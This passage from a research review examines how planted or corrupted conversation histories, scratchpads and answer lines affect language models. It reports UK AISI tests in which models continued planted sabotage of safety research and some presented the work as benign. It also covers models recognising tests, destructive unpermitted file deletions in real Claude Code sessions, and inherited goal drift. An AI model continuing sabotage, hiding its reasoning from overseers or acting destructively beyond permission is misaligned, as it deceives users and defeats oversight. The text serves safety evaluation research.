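A variant of the experiment, in which the user restated all the pieces in one last message, gives better evidence. GPT-4o averaged 76.6% on four tasks in this variant, compared with 90.9% when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. The earlier conversation lowered the average by 14 points even though the last message contained everything the model needed. But that conversation included the user's scattered messages as well as the model's replies. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the root cause is the model misreading what the user wants.

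Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, isolated the effect of the model's own earlier replies. They took finished conversations of this kind, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the model rewrite its last reply. They tested five models, including two from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures (51%) became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) became failures.

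The 51% overstates the benefit because models give varying answers to the same input, so some of those failures would have become successes on a second run with nothing changed. The net gain is a more reliable measure. It was 108 more successes in 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 points. Including the scored tasks and weighting every combination of model and task equally reduces the gain to 2.7 points. The same models had lost between 14 and 22 points when they received the instruction in pieces, so on balance their own earlier replies account for a small part of the loss.

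That balance hides both gains and losses, because earlier replies also contain useful work. Removing them raised scores by 22 points on writing commands for software tools but lowered scores by 13 points on programming, perhaps because the model had lost a good draft. DeepSeek V3.2 did 15 points worse without its replies. Context length does not explain the gains. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues replaced the original reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to the same length, and scores improved by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 when the word appeared only once.

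They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the score, though with about six attempts per conversation, some of those improvements must be due to chance. More tellingly, 58% of the replacements left the score unchanged, so the harm seems to come from particular replies. A reply's position in the conversation, recent or early, hardly predicted whether it mattered.

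Something similar happens in real chats. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 write replies within 150 recorded conversations between people and ChatGPT. A second model judged that 14% of the replies carried over something unwanted from earlier ones, such as a false fact or a task the user had since changed. In one example, a user asks for code that plots data with one method and later asks for a different method. The model keeps a setting from the old method, which causes a bug.

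When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with random text of the same length, the judge no longer found a problem in any of the 96 cases they retested. This result is largely expected, since a reply can hardly carry over an error that is no longer in the context. The original replies also came from the recorded conversations, so GPT-5.2 was continuing another model's turns labelled as its own, much as in the experiments with planted wrong answers.

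### Errors within a single reply

A model's own wrong statement can also mislead it later in the same reply. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with further false claims. For example, a model that has said 97 is not a prime number has to name a false factor to explain its answer. When the researchers presented the mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%, so the models had made many claims that they could recognise as false. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing.

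*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured the effect in longer factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. It compares the risk of an unsupported claim straight after another unsupported claim with the risk after a supported one:

RR = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

The ratio rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Unsupported claims might cluster because the model knows nothing about some topics, so the researchers repeated the calculation on answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. On those answers, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71. This control removes topics the model knows nothing about, but one half of an answer can still be harder than the other. The rise with size is also ambiguous. If larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, the denominator shrinks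 and the ratio grows, even if an error adds no more risk than it does in smaller models.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the errors, which allows a firmer conclusion about cause. The same wrong answer or faulty solution appeared either in the user's message or as a prefill in the model's own reply. The paper defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

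One model reached the right answer in 69.2% of cases when the error was in the user's message and in 59.9% when it was in the model's own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 13%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-thinking models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, while thinking models had little or none. Some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3.

The design cannot show that models miss these errors because the errors are their own, as the name suggests. A model that responds to a user's error begins a new reply, while a model with a prefilled error is in the middle of one, where the most likely continuation of a confident statement is more of the same. Tsui acknowledges that the error's position changes along with the label saying whose it is. Adding the word "Wait" after the prefilled error shrank the blind spot by 89%, although the error was still in the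 model's own reply, so the label alone does not prevent correction. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the datasets he examined for models that do not think at length, the median example contained no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets of thinking models' reasoning, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words.

The 64.5% applies to planted errors. Tsui also collected natural errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 64.5%, because they count every natural error, including those the model lacks the knowledge to fix. Still, they suggest that an agent may miss most of the mistakes in its old records even if the software presents them as somebody else's work.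 Zhang and colleagues report much higher rates, but for questions they had designed to produce errors of this kind.

### Imitation and deference to the user

Researchers had documented deference well before the pigeonholing study. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that a wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy on factual questions by up to 27%, and that even weakly stated beliefs affected the answers. Part of such a drop can be reasonable. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026), models' scores for judging social situations fell by 7.7 points on average when the user's account reflected an opposing belief. People's scores also fell, by 3.6 points, perhaps because a slanted account contains less information.

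Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, tested models on conversations in which the user and the model give conflicting descriptions of the same objects. The model must then describe one of those objects. The user speaks first in half the conversations, which balances any effect of order. Instruction-tuned open models significantly favoured the user's version, and commercial models did so to varying degrees.

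Nam and colleagues' multiple-choice results agree with this if we compare one wrong turn with one wrong suggestion. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | No planted answer | One wrong turn by the model | Five wrong turns by the model | One wrong suggestion by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
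| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

A single suggestion by the user did more damage than a single wrong turn in all three models, though in two of them repeated wrong turns did as much damage as one suggestion. The spatial test compared two wrong turns with one suggestion, so its similar averages don't mean that one wrong turn does as much damage as one suggestion. The averages here also combine very uneven results. After five wrong turns, Qwen3-4B lost only 2 points on a broad test of academic knowledge but 26 on the difficult science questions.

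Imitating earlier turns and deferring to the user appear to be separate tendencies. Gemma-2-2B chose the user's suggestion in 35% of its wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance, but chose the answer planted in its own earlier turns in 94% when there were five such turns. Qwen2.5-3B showed the reverse pattern, with 89% for the user's suggestion and 65% for the answer planted in five turns. If a single tendency explained both rates, we would expect the same model to score higher on both. The work on Llama-3.1-8B described earlier also suggests that the two are separate, since the heads that deferred to an opinion were not the ones that copied from the context.

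Models also imitate earlier replies when there is no user opinion to agree with and no mistake to repeat. Nam and colleagues put open-ended questions from real users to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave about 49 different replies in 50 attempts. When one of those replies appeared five times in the context, the average fell to 8 different replies. For GPT-4.1, it fell only from 48 to 46. On controversial claims, the commercial models reversed their usual position in 28% of answers when two planted turns took the opposite side, and in 18% when the user took it.

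The blind spot can be consistent with the evidence that models lean toward the user, even though Tsui's models corrected a user's error more readily than their own, because the experiments placed the model's error in different positions. Pan and colleagues and Nam and colleagues put it in a finished turn, before the model began a new reply, whereas Tsui put it in a reply that the model was still writing. A user's wrong suggestion can lower accuracy more than one mistake in the model's earlier turns, yet do less harm than the same mistake halfway through a reply.

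## Tests that hand a model a history of misconduct

A model's own knowledge is usually the only thing that might keep it from repeating a planted wrong answer, but developers also train models to avoid misconduct. Suppose the accounts agent's record shows that it read the due date correctly, deliberately scheduled the payment late and told the manager it would arrive on time. A model that takes over this record could continue the deception, correct the date and tell the manager, or simply move on to the next invoice. Researchers have studied such situations by giving models records that another model produced.

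### Continuing a sabotaged research task

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, an April 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes 297 test scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and completes a whole task without human help. The scenarios differ in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatens the tested model's continued operation.

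In the unprompted version, the model starts the task itself. In the continuation version, a separate model first writes a realistic record in which the agent reasons about sabotage or begins to carry it out. The institute cuts this record off at various points, and the tested model continues from there. Language models grade the results and people review them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which the graders also received notes for each scenario on what good and poor work would look like and how a model might sabotage it.

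None of the four models tested in April sabotaged the research unprompted. When given a record that already contained sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

The unprompted runs are the clean context, so the planted record raised the rate from zero to a few per cent. Planted wrong answers had a far larger effect on the models in the previous section, but the two measures differ because a model can repeat a wrong answer in one token, whereas continuing sabotage takes further deliberate steps. The rates also count only active continuation, so a model that finished the task in good faith without noticing the earlier sabotage could leave the damage in place and still pass.

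The institute also compared the models' reasoning with what they told the user in cases where the planted record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign in 65% of such cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The institute does not know why. Mythos Preview may have copied this behavior if the planted records already concealed the sabotage in the same way, but that would not explain why the other two models rarely did so.

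### Results for later models

Anthropic publishes the institute's findings in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that an earlier version of that model continued the sabotage in 12% of cases. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cover newer models and repeat the test on some older ones. For the later round, the table uses the July figures, which match the June figures after rounding.

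| Model | Active continuation, April 2026 | Active continuation, later round |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | not reported |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | not reported | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | not reported | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | not reported | 0.1% |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. Between the rounds, the institute made its scenarios more realistic, set all models to a very high reasoning effort and switched to the released versions of the older models. Any of these changes could explain why Mythos Preview's rate fell by three-quarters and Opus 4.7 lost its perfect score.

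Comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 is more informative because the institute tested both in the same way. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs. At Mythos 5's rate, it would have done so about 200 times. Anthropic considers the two models comparable at AI research, so greater ability alone does not make a model more likely to continue. Something in their training presumably explains the difference, but the cards do not identify it.

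The figures on concealment are less reliable. In June, the institute found a gap between reasoning and output in 69% of the runs in which Mythos 5 continued the sabotage, compared with 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and none for Opus 4.8. If the two Opus models had about as many runs as Opus 5, each continued the sabotage only about a dozen times, so their percentages are based on very few cases. The July rates are much lower, at 15.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.0% for Mythos Preview, probably because the institute calculated them over a different set of runs.

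Anthropic called Mythos Preview's result disappointing but considered it a fairly narrow weakness, since the model did not start sabotage on its own. The institute agrees that models may never encounter such records in real use. But it points out in the June card that a small misdeed could escalate, or a user's bad intentions could become clear only halfway through a task. One misbehaving agent could also spread its behaviour to others by writing the history they continue from. Such handovers are routine among agents that store and reload trajectories.

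The published series is incomplete. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most other measures of alignment.

### Inheriting a weaker model's drift

A model can also inherit a departure from its instructions that is much milder than sabotage. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulation in which an agent manages the money of a fictional hedge fund. Its standing instructions tell it to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to put the environment first. Each stock serves one goal at the expense of the other. The researchers measured drift, the agent's departure from its assigned goal, as

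GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B₁ − B₂) / B

B₁ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B₂ the money in stocks that work against it, and B the total budget. An agent that keeps everything in profitable stocks scores 0, one that splits the money evenly scores 0.5, and one that moves it all to environmental stocks scores 1.

From a clean start, GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps of this pressure, while the newer models showed little or no drift. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift. Thinking models resisted better, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

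Some of this drift comes from the investments the new model inherits along with the weaker model's messages, rather than from imitation. The score depends on where the money is, so a model that inherits the wrong stocks keeps the old score until it sells them. This happened in a variant where the instructions set an environmental goal for 32 steps and then switched it to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund for those steps and ten more before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

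Menon and colleagues count failing to sell stocks already held as drift because the instructions say to use the whole budget. GPT-5-mini no longer followed the goal perfectly when they removed the explicit statement that the budget includes those stocks, so misunderstanding explains some of the drift. The failure resembles that of an accounts agent that dates new payments correctly but never cancels the wrong one already in the system. The rising drift of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash is better evidence of imitation, because inaction alone would not make the score worse.

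The researchers repeated the experiments in a simulated emergency department. The agent has instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while patient deaths and messages from the administration push it to treat the most severe cases first. Drift is the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the maximum possible. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure.

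Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The agent can also correct the order directly, with no old purchases to undo. The models' values may matter too, since "drift" here means treating the sickest people first, which many would consider better than following the instructions. With five runs per experiment here and ten in the stock simulation, small differences between models mean little.

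In one experiment, each model continued from its own history instead of another model's. It ran the fund for profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Sonnet 4.5 with thinking also did well. The history contained no misconduct, because each model had been following its instructions at the time, but the result shows that a model's own past actions can outweigh its current instructions.

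Obedience in a simpler test also doesn't predict resistance to drift. When a user message directly contradicted the standing instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the instructions more often than any other model except the two from the GPT-5 family. But it was among the models most affected by an inherited record.

### Narrow examples and broad misconduct

In these simulations, the inherited record and the new steps belong to the same task. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples of bad conduct in one narrow area would also affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. With 64 examples, three leading models gave broadly misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time, depending on the model and the set of examples. With 256 examples, the highest rate was 58%.

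The increase resembles the one Halawi and colleagues found, where harm grew as they added wrong demonstrations. Copying individual answers cannot explain it here, because the new questions were on a different subject. The increase fits the theory that a model infers what kind of author wrote the text it is reading. In about two-thirds of the misaligned answers with written reasoning, the model justified itself by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona.

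Researchers first observed this spread, known as emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training on a small dataset. It may work differently when it happens through context. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that resembled the harmful training data. They measured resemblance by comparing the original model's internal activity on the prompts and on the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73.

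When they instead prompted models to adopt a harmful persona, the pattern disappeared. Bad conduct from the context might therefore spread more evenly across topics than bad conduct from fine-tuning. This is still a guess for Afonin and colleagues' experiments, which used a series of examples rather than a persona prompt.

### Whether models notice that someone else wrote their turns

All the handover tests share a weakness. The tested model may be able to detect that it did not write the record the software presents as its own. It might then treat the earlier misconduct as someone else's and behave better than it would after its own, or treat the whole exercise as fiction and behave worse.

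In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured whether models recognize planted text. They used harmless questions so that a model's objection to bad conduct would not be mistaken for recognition. They wrote 1,527 questions about preferences, such as whether the model would choose independent or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then planted text arguing for one of the options, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or in an earlier turn.

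The researchers recorded two outcomes. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, correctly says that it did not write the text. Resistance means that its final answer departs from the one the planted text favours. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of planted passages that opposed its preference, depending on where they stood, and never disowned text it had really written. The paper combines the two rates as

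balanced accuracy = (share of planted text detected + share of genuine text accepted) / 2

Guessing would give 50%. Opus 4.5 did best on planted reasoning, where it scored (35% + 100%) / 2, or about 68%. These figures are a lower bound, because the model had to answer without reasoning first. With the most effective prompt Wang and colleagues tried, it detected 95% of planted reasoning.

Detection accuracy was only weakly correlated with resistance (0.08 across all models and conditions). Opus 4.5 resisted 28% of the planted earlier turns without identifying them as not its own, and it identified 4% but went along with them anyway. Resistance depended mainly on whether the planted text opposed the model's usual preference, while detection depended more on whether the writing style matched the model's. A model that refuses to continue a record of sabotage may therefore be reacting to the sabotage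 without recognising that someone else wrote the record.

Wang and colleagues also tried records of serious misconduct like those in the institute's test. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. They had no control group, because it is hard to get a model to produce such misconduct, so nobody knows how often Opus 4.5 would also disown its own misconduct. Their tests on ordinary programming tasks suggest that this could happen often. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful attempts. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models more readily claimed attempts that had succeeded. Some of the apparent recognition came from hidden formatting tags the test software had accidentally added to the messages.

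In a more controlled test, the researchers replaced single turns in 2,772 conversations. Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at telling which turns had been replaced. Given one original and one replaced turn, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the models were asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Models that don't object to their history in a test may therefore still be able to tell that it was altered.

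### How models react to their own text

Models also respond differently to their own text in ways they do not report. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured this through entropy, which here means the model's uncertainty about the next token. Nam and colleagues calculated entropy over whole answers instead.

Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This held in both directions for every pair, so it can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and grew to 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) in models with about 70 billion. That is roughly equivalent to choosing among 10% to 50% more tokens when reading another model's text.

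The difference comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from each stage, the difference was essentially absent before that training. It appeared after the training's first stage, but only for text in the assistant's turns. Later stages extended it to other text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that part of the effect comes from an internal signal of surprise, which rises when the latest token is one the model had predicted to be unlikely. The signal is weaker on the model's own text, so its predictions stay confident. This does not require the model to represent who wrote the text, so "recognition" may be too strong a word. When the researchers asked models directly whether someone had planted part of a reply, the models often answered correctly, but they used a different internal mechanism.

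In the continuation tests, a record written by another model therefore changes the tested model's predictions, even if its output never mentions the record's origin. This could increase or decrease misconduct. Less confident predictions make it easier for the model to depart from the planted course of action, but they also make its behaviour less typical of how it acts on its own text.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In the continuation runs, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test 1.3% of the time and Opus 5 did so 2.8% of the time. When the institute asked directly, however, all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from records of real use. In a harder comparison, between real records and artificial copies of them, Opus 5 picked correctly 95% of the time and Mythos 5 did so 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Opus 5's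 near-zero rate of continued sabotage could therefore be partly due to its recognising the test, although Mythos 5 also usually picked correctly and continued the sabotage far more often.

Using records of real misbehaviour avoids some of these problems. Anthropic collected sessions of its staff using Claude Code in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session just before the destructive act and had both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both models' sessions, but even with these real histories, the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced them.

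Both models acted destructively less than half the time, even at points where one of them had done so before. Some of that decline is due to chance, because Anthropic chose the sessions for their bad outcome. Each session stops before the misdeed, so the experiment measures how readily a model starts to misbehave in a tempting situation, not what it would do after reading a misdeed of its own.

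## Experiments that corrupt a model's written reasoning

Unlike a planted turn, which is a finished message, a scratchpad is text the model is still writing and will base its answer on. To test whether a mistake in the scratchpad affects the answer, researchers cut the reasoning off at a chosen step, insert an error and let the model continue. They then compare its answer with the one it gives after the intact reasoning.

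In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) use a problem about Mark, who has 14 buttons. One friend gives him three times that number, and he then gives half of all his buttons to another friend. The correct working is 14 × 3 = 42, 42 + 14 = 56, and 56 ÷ 2 = 28. The researchers cut the solution off after the second step and changed 56 to 54. GPT-4o-mini continued with 54 ÷ 2 = 27 and answered 27. With the intact working, it answered 28.

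The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer at all. The paper tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. A second model rewrote one sentence of the assistant's reasoning to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. The answer changed roughly 52% of the time on algebra problems but only 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over the possible positions of the mistake.

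The assistant scored 96% on those science questions with or without written reasoning, so it hardly needed the text the researchers had corrupted. If an answer stays the same after researchers insert an error, the model may have corrected the error, or the answer may never have depended on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the influence of written reasoning to task difficulty. Tests of whether a model can recover from errors therefore need problems that it cannot solve without written reasoning.

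### Kinds of error and model size

Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models partial solutions to school mathematics problems, using five kinds of corruption and 100 problems for each kind. They define robustness as accuracy after the corrupted solution divided by accuracy after the intact one. The last column of the table shows how much this ratio rose, on average, when model size increased tenfold.

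| Corruption | Average drop in accuracy | Largest drop | Rise in robustness per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in one equation | 18.0 points | 58 points (Ministral 3B) | 0.194 |
| Switch to another unit, such as minutes to seconds | 8.6 points | 33 points (Ministral 3B) | 0.065 |
| Claim that the problem's author believes a false equation | 2.8 points | 17 points (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.026 |
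| Missing steps | 2.2 points | 15 points (Ministral 3B) | 0.031 |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | 0.4 points | 6 points (Ministral 3B) | 0.006 |

Arithmetic errors did the most damage to small models, and their effect shrank the most as model size increased. The two smallest models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, lost 58 and 56 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35, GPT-5.2 lost 7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost nothing. The direction of this trend is more reliable than the slopes in the table, because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models, which aren't published.

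Unit changes remained a problem for some large models, and GPT-5.2 lost 8 points to them. Part of that loss may come from the scoring, because some questions ask how long something takes without naming a unit. A model that answers correctly in seconds could be marked wrong because the answer key uses minutes.

The larger models may also have had an easier task than correcting their own reasoning. Several replies refer to "the partial solution", and Gemini 3 Flash called one inserted error a typo, which suggests that the corrupted text was presented to the models as someone else's work. The models Tsui tested corrected an error much more readily in a user's message than in the middle of their own reply.

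### Recovery in thinking models

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, corrupted each model's own scratchpad. They tested nine open thinking models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved, and on smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each scratchpad at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and applied one of seven interventions:

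- a correct next step written by another model
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- random characters scattered through the latest step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia in place of the latest step
- a wrong next step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The model then continued eight times from each altered scratchpad. The researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. By this measure, most models recovered almost every time from most interventions. Early interventions did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model was the least robust. The two strongest models stayed above 99% robustness even after five wrong steps separated by the model's own reasoning.

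Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's reasoning after an intervention at the 30% mark, to separate the quality of the scratchpad from the ability of the model. The table shows the share of problems on which the continuing model was robust.

| Model that continued | Scratchpad by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Scratchpad by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Scratchpad by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
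| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued the reasoning. A scratchpad from the strongest model improved the weakest model's result by less than 2 points. But the interventions may not have caused all of the weakest model's failures. The researchers selected problems that every model had already solved, and a small model can solve a problem once and fail on the next try even when nothing has changed.

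Recovery also takes extra tokens. After a wrong step, the scratchpads were on average 58% longer than the originals, but most of that increase comes from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. It wrote about five times as much as before after nearly every intervention, including a correct step from another model, so its extra length has little to do with errors. Without that model, the average increase after a wrong step is 16%. The irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning much more, by between 53% and 167% in seven of the other eight models and by 665% in the smallest.

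### Doubt and changes of style

The paraphrase reduced accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to leave the content unchanged. von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". In ordinary reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The models then continued in the more assertive style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. When the paraphrase came at the 10% mark, four out of five models also wrote about 60% less, as if they had stopped checking.

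The paraphrase replaced everything up to the cut, whereas the other interventions altered or added only one step, so some of the harm may come from the amount of unfamiliar text. Still, the finding suggests a risk for agents that summarise their own work. A summary of the accounts agent's notes that shortens "probably due on 6 May, check the date format" to "due on 6 May" removes the words most likely to prompt a check.

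Expressions of doubt instead rose sharply right after the other interventions, then returned to normal within about five sentences. They were slightly more common in attempts that ended in a right answer, which is weak evidence that doubt causes recovery. To test this directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems. This raised robustness by 20.5 points when the intervention was an unrelated chain of reasoning at the 10% mark, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step, wherever the step appeared.

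In Tsui's experiments, adding "Wait" removed most of the blind spot in models that do not think at length. Thinking models often write "Wait" unprompted after an inserted error, so adding it helps them less. Developers could also train models on text that begins with errors so that they learn to recover.

### The final answer line

Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 28." *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this line can determine the results of a corruption study. Garcia gave models a school mathematics problem with a finished solution and asked for the answer. He corrupted the reasoning in some solutions, the answer line in others, and both in a third group. The table shows accuracy on 300 problems per condition for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

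| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 5 points as long as the answer line was right, but corrupting only the answer line lowered it by 60 points or more. The correct steps still helped somewhat, since accuracy was much lower when both parts were wrong. The 3-billion-parameter model got only 6% of problems right without a solution to read, so it was using the text when it had one.

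The model could also use the reasoning steps when there was no answer line. In a harder version of the test, it got 58% right from correct reasoning alone, but when Garcia added a wrong answer line, it gave that wrong answer 87% of the time. It followed a wrong answer line in 69% of cases when it had written the solutions itself, about the same as for solutions by others.

Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered the 3-billion-weight model's accuracy by 76 points, but most of that drop came from damage to one sentence, the answer line. When Garcia removed that line and left the rest of the reasoning in place, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and corrupting the middle third lowered it by 6. A large drop from corrupting the last third therefore doesn't by itself show that the decisive reasoning happens there, although this is a common inference.

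How far this changes the earlier studies depends on what text the model still had in front of it:

- **Lanham and colleagues.** Garcia repeated what he describes as their procedure on an open model, and the conclusion about the last steps reversed. But he corrupted parts of finished solutions, whereas their assistant wrote everything after the mistake itself, including any answer line. Their result for inserted mistakes therefore largely stands. A companion test, in which they cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer at once, is more exposed, because the last sentence they cut off often stated the answer.
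- **Aravindan and Kejriwal.** In their printed example of irrelevant remarks, the full solution is still there, including the sentence that gives the right answer. The tiny drop for this corruption may show only that models can copy an answer. Their arithmetic errors are less affected, since in the examples the text stops at the wrong result and the model has to work out the rest.
- **von Recum and colleagues.** They deleted everything after the intervention, which avoids the problem in its simplest form. But a thinking model may state a likely answer halfway through and spend the rest of its scratchpad checking it. Late errors would then look harmless because the right answer was already on the page. Repeating the test with those early statements removed would show how much of the timing effect is real.

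Larger models tend to follow the wrong answer line less often, though the decline is uneven. On one version of the test, Qwen 2.5 models followed it 59% of the time with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. When the wrong line was more forceful, the 7-billion-parameter model followed it every time. Qwen3-14B, a newer model, still followed it 48% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed it 98% of the time, so training on a reasoning model's output did not protect it.

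The position of the wrong answer also mattered. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed it 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question.

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found in *Process or Result?* that large thinking models can adopt a wrong result when the arithmetic is hard. They changed one digit in the 15-digit product of two numbers and presented the altered reasoning to DeepSeek-R1 as its own earlier reasoning. The model adopted the altered product, although it had solved the same multiplication correctly unaided. Changing more digits made the models more likely to detect the error. The study included only six word problems, so it shows that the failure can happen in large models but not how often.

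Garcia's finding applies when a model reads reasoning that is already complete. While a model is still writing, the steps help it reach the answer. When Garcia stopped the small model after its first step, it could give fewer than 4% of the answers it would eventually get right. Agents both write new reasoning and read finished records from memory. The accounts agent's first trajectory closely matches the case of correct evidence with a wrong last line, and a small model that retrieves it may well follow its ending, "payment scheduled for 6 May".

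### Right answers after wrong reasoning

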